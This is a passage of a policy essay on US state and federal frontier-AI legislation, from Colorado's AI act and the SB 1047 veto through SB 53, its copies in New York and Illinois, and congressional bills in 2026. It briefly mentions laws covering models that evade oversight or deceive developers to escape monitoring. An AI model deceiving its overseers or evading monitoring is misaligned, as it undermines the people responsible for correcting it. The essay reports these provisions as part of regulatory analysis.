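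But more than two and a half years will have passed between the first signature and the first day anybody is protected. Meanwhile, companies had to plan for duties that kept changing and were then partly dropped. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate that complying with a similar California rule, aimed at larger businesses, would cost about $20,000 per company in the first year.

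Supporters of the original act also lost its central duty. This counts against Herbert Lin's theory that companies will help repair a law once they have to comply with it. Colorado's companies did not yet have to comply, and each postponement gave them a reason to hold out for better terms. A distant start date makes a bill easier to sign but leaves its supporters with less bargaining power. The comparison with SB 1047 is imperfect, since Colorado's act affected employers, lenders and landlords of all kinds, while California's would have covered a handful of developers. Colorado's sponsors had many more opponents to satisfy as a result.

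### False reassurance

Colorado's legislators kept returning to their law largely because businesses complained about it. A law too weak to bother anyone doesn't draw such complaints, but it may still make people feel safer.

After SB 1047 was amended in August 2024, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founders of the nonprofit Transparency Coalition, wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared the bill to a law that held an offshore driller to account only after a spill, but the comparison overlooks the injunctions the state could still seek. They worried more that legislators would ignore AI in later sessions because they believed SB 1047 "took care of all that". Yet they hoped that the bill, if it passed, would be a foundation for further legislation, and they stopped short of saying that no law would be better.

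Cigarette warnings are a worrying precedent. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line over anything stronger, and fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule then preempted stronger state ones. The law was both weak and entrenched, which is worse than either fault alone. But much of the harm came from preemption, and a California statute cannot preempt New York's.

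A law might falsely reassure companies too. Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterward. A developer that has published a safety plan might take risks it would otherwise have avoided, or point to the plan when someone questions its conduct. This is a guess about companies based on research about individuals. Under SB 1047, publishing a plan would also have given developers limited protection, because a court could still have found that they had not taken reasonable care. The worry is stronger for laws that require little beyond publication.

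Newsom made false reassurance a central reason for his veto. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but denied that "we must settle for a solution" that wasn't informed by better evidence about where AI was heading. Although the governor said he shared the bill's aim, he directly rejected the maxim's advice.

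Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left small models alone. A bill that also covered them would have been "more likely to be vetoed, not less likely", he wrote, and only weeks earlier Newsom had been warning about the bill's chilling effect on the industry. Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for protecting small entrepreneurs, apparently without noticing this objection in his veto message. Alexander said that nobody had opposed SB 1047 for regulating small models too little. Ball was the only commentator Mowshowitz found who took at least some of the message at face value, though Mowshowitz allowed that Newsom might turn out to want a broader law.

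Mowshowitz was probably right about the politics, but an argument made from a bad motive can still be correct. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was already falling, as Bommasani and colleagues noted the following year, citing DeepSeek's R1. Because no agency could lower SB 1047's cost threshold, the law would not have covered a cheap and dangerous model until the legislature amended it. Supporters should have worried about that gap, though the veto left expensive models uncovered as well.

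## What followed the veto of SB 1047

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder replacement, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and members of Congress have proposed much stronger ones. Some of the predictions people made at the time of the veto can now be checked.

### The forecasts

Samuel Hammond, the economist who thought opponents would regret refusing a narrow bill, expected California's next attempt to be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell". More than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had backed SB 1047 in the final weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar fear. When another commentator suggested that the bill would come back stronger, he replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it would come back "wrong", as an ever longer list of things companies must and must not let an AI do. He thought SB 1047 was probably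 the lightest-touch bill "that we were ever going to get". He allowed that things could still go well, for instance if a much more capable model changed the politics.

Dean Ball also feared use-based regulation, but he welcomed the veto. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he complained that the bill was so broad that nobody had properly debated some large parts of it, such as the identity checks on data center customers. He suggested splitting it up, and thought serious work on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency alone would probably produce "something sensible".

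Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bailey expected the veto to lead to more pragmatic policy (*Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024). He wanted more research and transparency, and objected most to liability. He compared it to penalizing carmakers for road accidents, though carmakers are liable when a defect causes the accident. Gary Marcus and Herbert Lin had feared that a veto would leave no law at all.

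### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group led by three academics: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Mowshowitz took Li's role as a sign that use-based rules were coming.

He was wrong about that. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection, all for developers of frontier models. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes the irony that these proposals mostly matched what Newsom had vetoed, except that the group said little about liability.

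In July Senator Wiener expanded SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to follow the group's advice. Legislators then cut it back twice, on August 29 and September 5. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted which change, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions", though his spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. The Assembly passed the amended bill 57 to 7, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8.

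The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53, as described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two days before the final vote.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
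| Safety plans | Published with redactions; the Attorney General could see the full plan | Published with redactions; the state has no right to see the full plan |
| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care; no release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | No duty of care; no ban on release |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
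| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum fines | 10 percent of the cost of training computation; 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million (earlier drafts: $10 million) |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53's fines, unlike SB 1047's large ones, do not depend on harm or imminent danger. The Attorney General can fine a company for failing to publish or follow its safety plan, which partly answers Marcus's complaint about having to wait for a disaster.

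SB 53 also requires the largest developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are not public.

SB 53 is hard to reconcile with Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Like SB 1047, it covers only the largest models, whether or not anyone uses them in high-risk settings. The September amendments removed models below the computing threshold from the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies covered by the law: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Newsom had also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds, but SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.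 This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the governor's real objection was to the burden on industry.

### Who accepted it

Ball gave SB 53 a 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of September, and the governor signed it on September 29. Ball doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but told Transformer "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". The bill was close to what he had proposed a year earlier, keeping SB 1047's transparency requirements and some of its whistleblower protection while dropping its liability provisions and data center rules.

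Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, but it was the only company to publicly support SB 53. After the veto, its co-founder Jack Clark had described the core of SB 1047 as meaningful safety policies and "some way of checking they're following their own policies". SB 53 requires safety policies but provides few ways to check that companies follow them. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes praised the law for moving "towards" their principle of "trust but verify", according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). By then legislators had deleted the bill's main means of verification, independent audits that were originally due to start in 2030.

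The rest of the industry was harder to win over. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 as it had SB 1047, this time objecting that the bill would create paperwork and expose trade secrets. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Lin had predicted that opponents would have little reason to help write a substitute once they had killed SB 1047, and most of them did little to help. He did not foresee that Newsom, who had vetoed the bill, would commission the substitute himself.

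### Who thought it gave away too much

Many complaints were about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company must report such a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Whoever holds the weights can train away the model's safeguards, so by the time someone is hurt, it may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that any such theft should be a "huge, huge red flag". The July draft would have required companies to report any such theft.

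Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 sets no standard for an adequate risk assessment and lets a company release a model that fails the company's own tests. It considers the bill weaker than SB 1047 and attributes the weakening to politics, not technical difficulty. The comparison is a little generous to SB 1047, which banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk but did not define any tests for that risk.

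In Syracuse University's *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate* (2025), Professor Ekbia complained that the law relies on whistleblowers "and their acts of conscience" when it should hold companies liable. As the title suggests, he accepted the law anyway. Some liability may return indirectly. Transformer pointed out that published safety plans could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in lawsuits under ordinary law.

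Whether the veto led to better policy depends on what was wrong with SB 1047. If the problem was liability, as Bailey thought, California got a better law a year later. Marcus thought even the amended bill was too weak, so by his standard California waited a year for an even weaker law. Mowshowitz was clearly wrong that no lighter bill would ever come.

### How the text spread

Newsom hoped that SB 53 would be "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. New York adopted much of it, and its RAISE Act lost some stronger provisions as a result. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. That version would also have made companies report incidents that merely increased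 the risk of serious harm.

New York's final act was amended to align with California's law, which bans no releases. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes both states as requiring actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. New York had closed the loophole that worried Tsalidis, but reopened it by copying California. In return, it got an oversight office, which California does not have.

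Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's bill, SB 315, closely mirrors the California and New York laws. But the bill also requires audits, which California had deleted. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the three states meant their laws to fit together. Because the laws share a scope and definitions, the Illinois audits should cover mostly the same companies that California decided not to audit. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the combined requirements could become a de facto national standard.

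Bailey now approves of the approach, and in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Other critics of regulation see the copying itself as the danger. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* counts more than 1,500 state bills related to AI and warns that the worst ideas are spreading fastest.

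The critics who feared entrenchment were right that other states would copy the first law, SB 53. Its definitions spread within months, before anyone could know how well they worked. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints under the law are not due until January 1, 2027. But the copies were not identical, and Illinois's addition suggests that a state can improve on a weak text.

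The evidence so far is against the fear that a weak law would make legislators lose interest, at least outside California. But the public may not have learned much. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The groups were lobbying for a stronger law, and SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so California officials may know more than the letter implies.

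### The argument moves to Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers publish safety frameworks much like those required by California's SB 53. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft borrowed heavily from the state definitions but dropped the requirement that an incident cause actual harm. The federal drafters had thus already fixed one of SB 53's faults, but they also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which SB 53 covers.

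Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. In an article supporting the bill, the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball is a senior fellow, explained that it would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, came close to quoting the maxim in a statement published by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." By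 mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Some of the groups that had asked Newsom to sign an imperfect bill were now setting conditions for a federal law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of SB 1047, and Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, signed the September letter. Its minimum terms were binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no preemption of stronger state laws. These conditions were consistent with the groups' earlier position, because a weak federal law could now have wiped out the laws that three states had already passed.

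Holding out seems to have cost them little. By December there were three serious proposals in Congress, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ as follows:

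- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check models. Obernolte has not put his name to it.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer.

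Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act but admit that none of the bills is perfect. Their biggest worry is the 18-month delay before most of the act's measures would start. A similar delay helped opponents of Colorado's AI act get its central duty removed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill they passed.

Events in Washington seem to support Hammond's forecast of regret more than events in Sacramento do. A licensing system or a cap on the pace of AI development would constrain companies far more than SB 1047. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as one of the most radical proposals in American legislative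 history. Even the Trump administration has set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. But Congress has passed none of these bills, and companies should regret the veto only if signing SB 1047 would have made such measures less likely.

### What else changed

There is little reason to think it would have. Bullock dates the change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The September letter cited several whistleblowers and a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents. SB 1047's audits and safety plans might have prevented some of those incidents, but they would not have stopped models from becoming more capable.

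National politics changed twice. Five weeks after the veto, Trump won the presidential election, and his administration spent most of its first year or so trying to block state AI laws. Wiener was negotiating SB 53 while Congress and the White House were threatening to override whatever he passed, which may partly explain why the bill was mild. Later, the administration itself began to take the risks seriously. Nobody making a forecast in September 2024 could have known about either change, so the correct forecasts were partly lucky.

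This is also only one case. Newsom had publicly promised to find an alternative, and Wiener was still in the Senate to write it. In another state a veto might have ended the matter, as Marcus feared. And since New York and Illinois borrowed so much from the first law that California enacted, they might have borrowed from SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it, including its audits and its duty of reasonable care. If so, supporters lost much more than a year to the veto. But a stricter California law might instead have driven the industry to push harder for preemption in 2025, when it had White House support, and the states might have ended up with no such laws.
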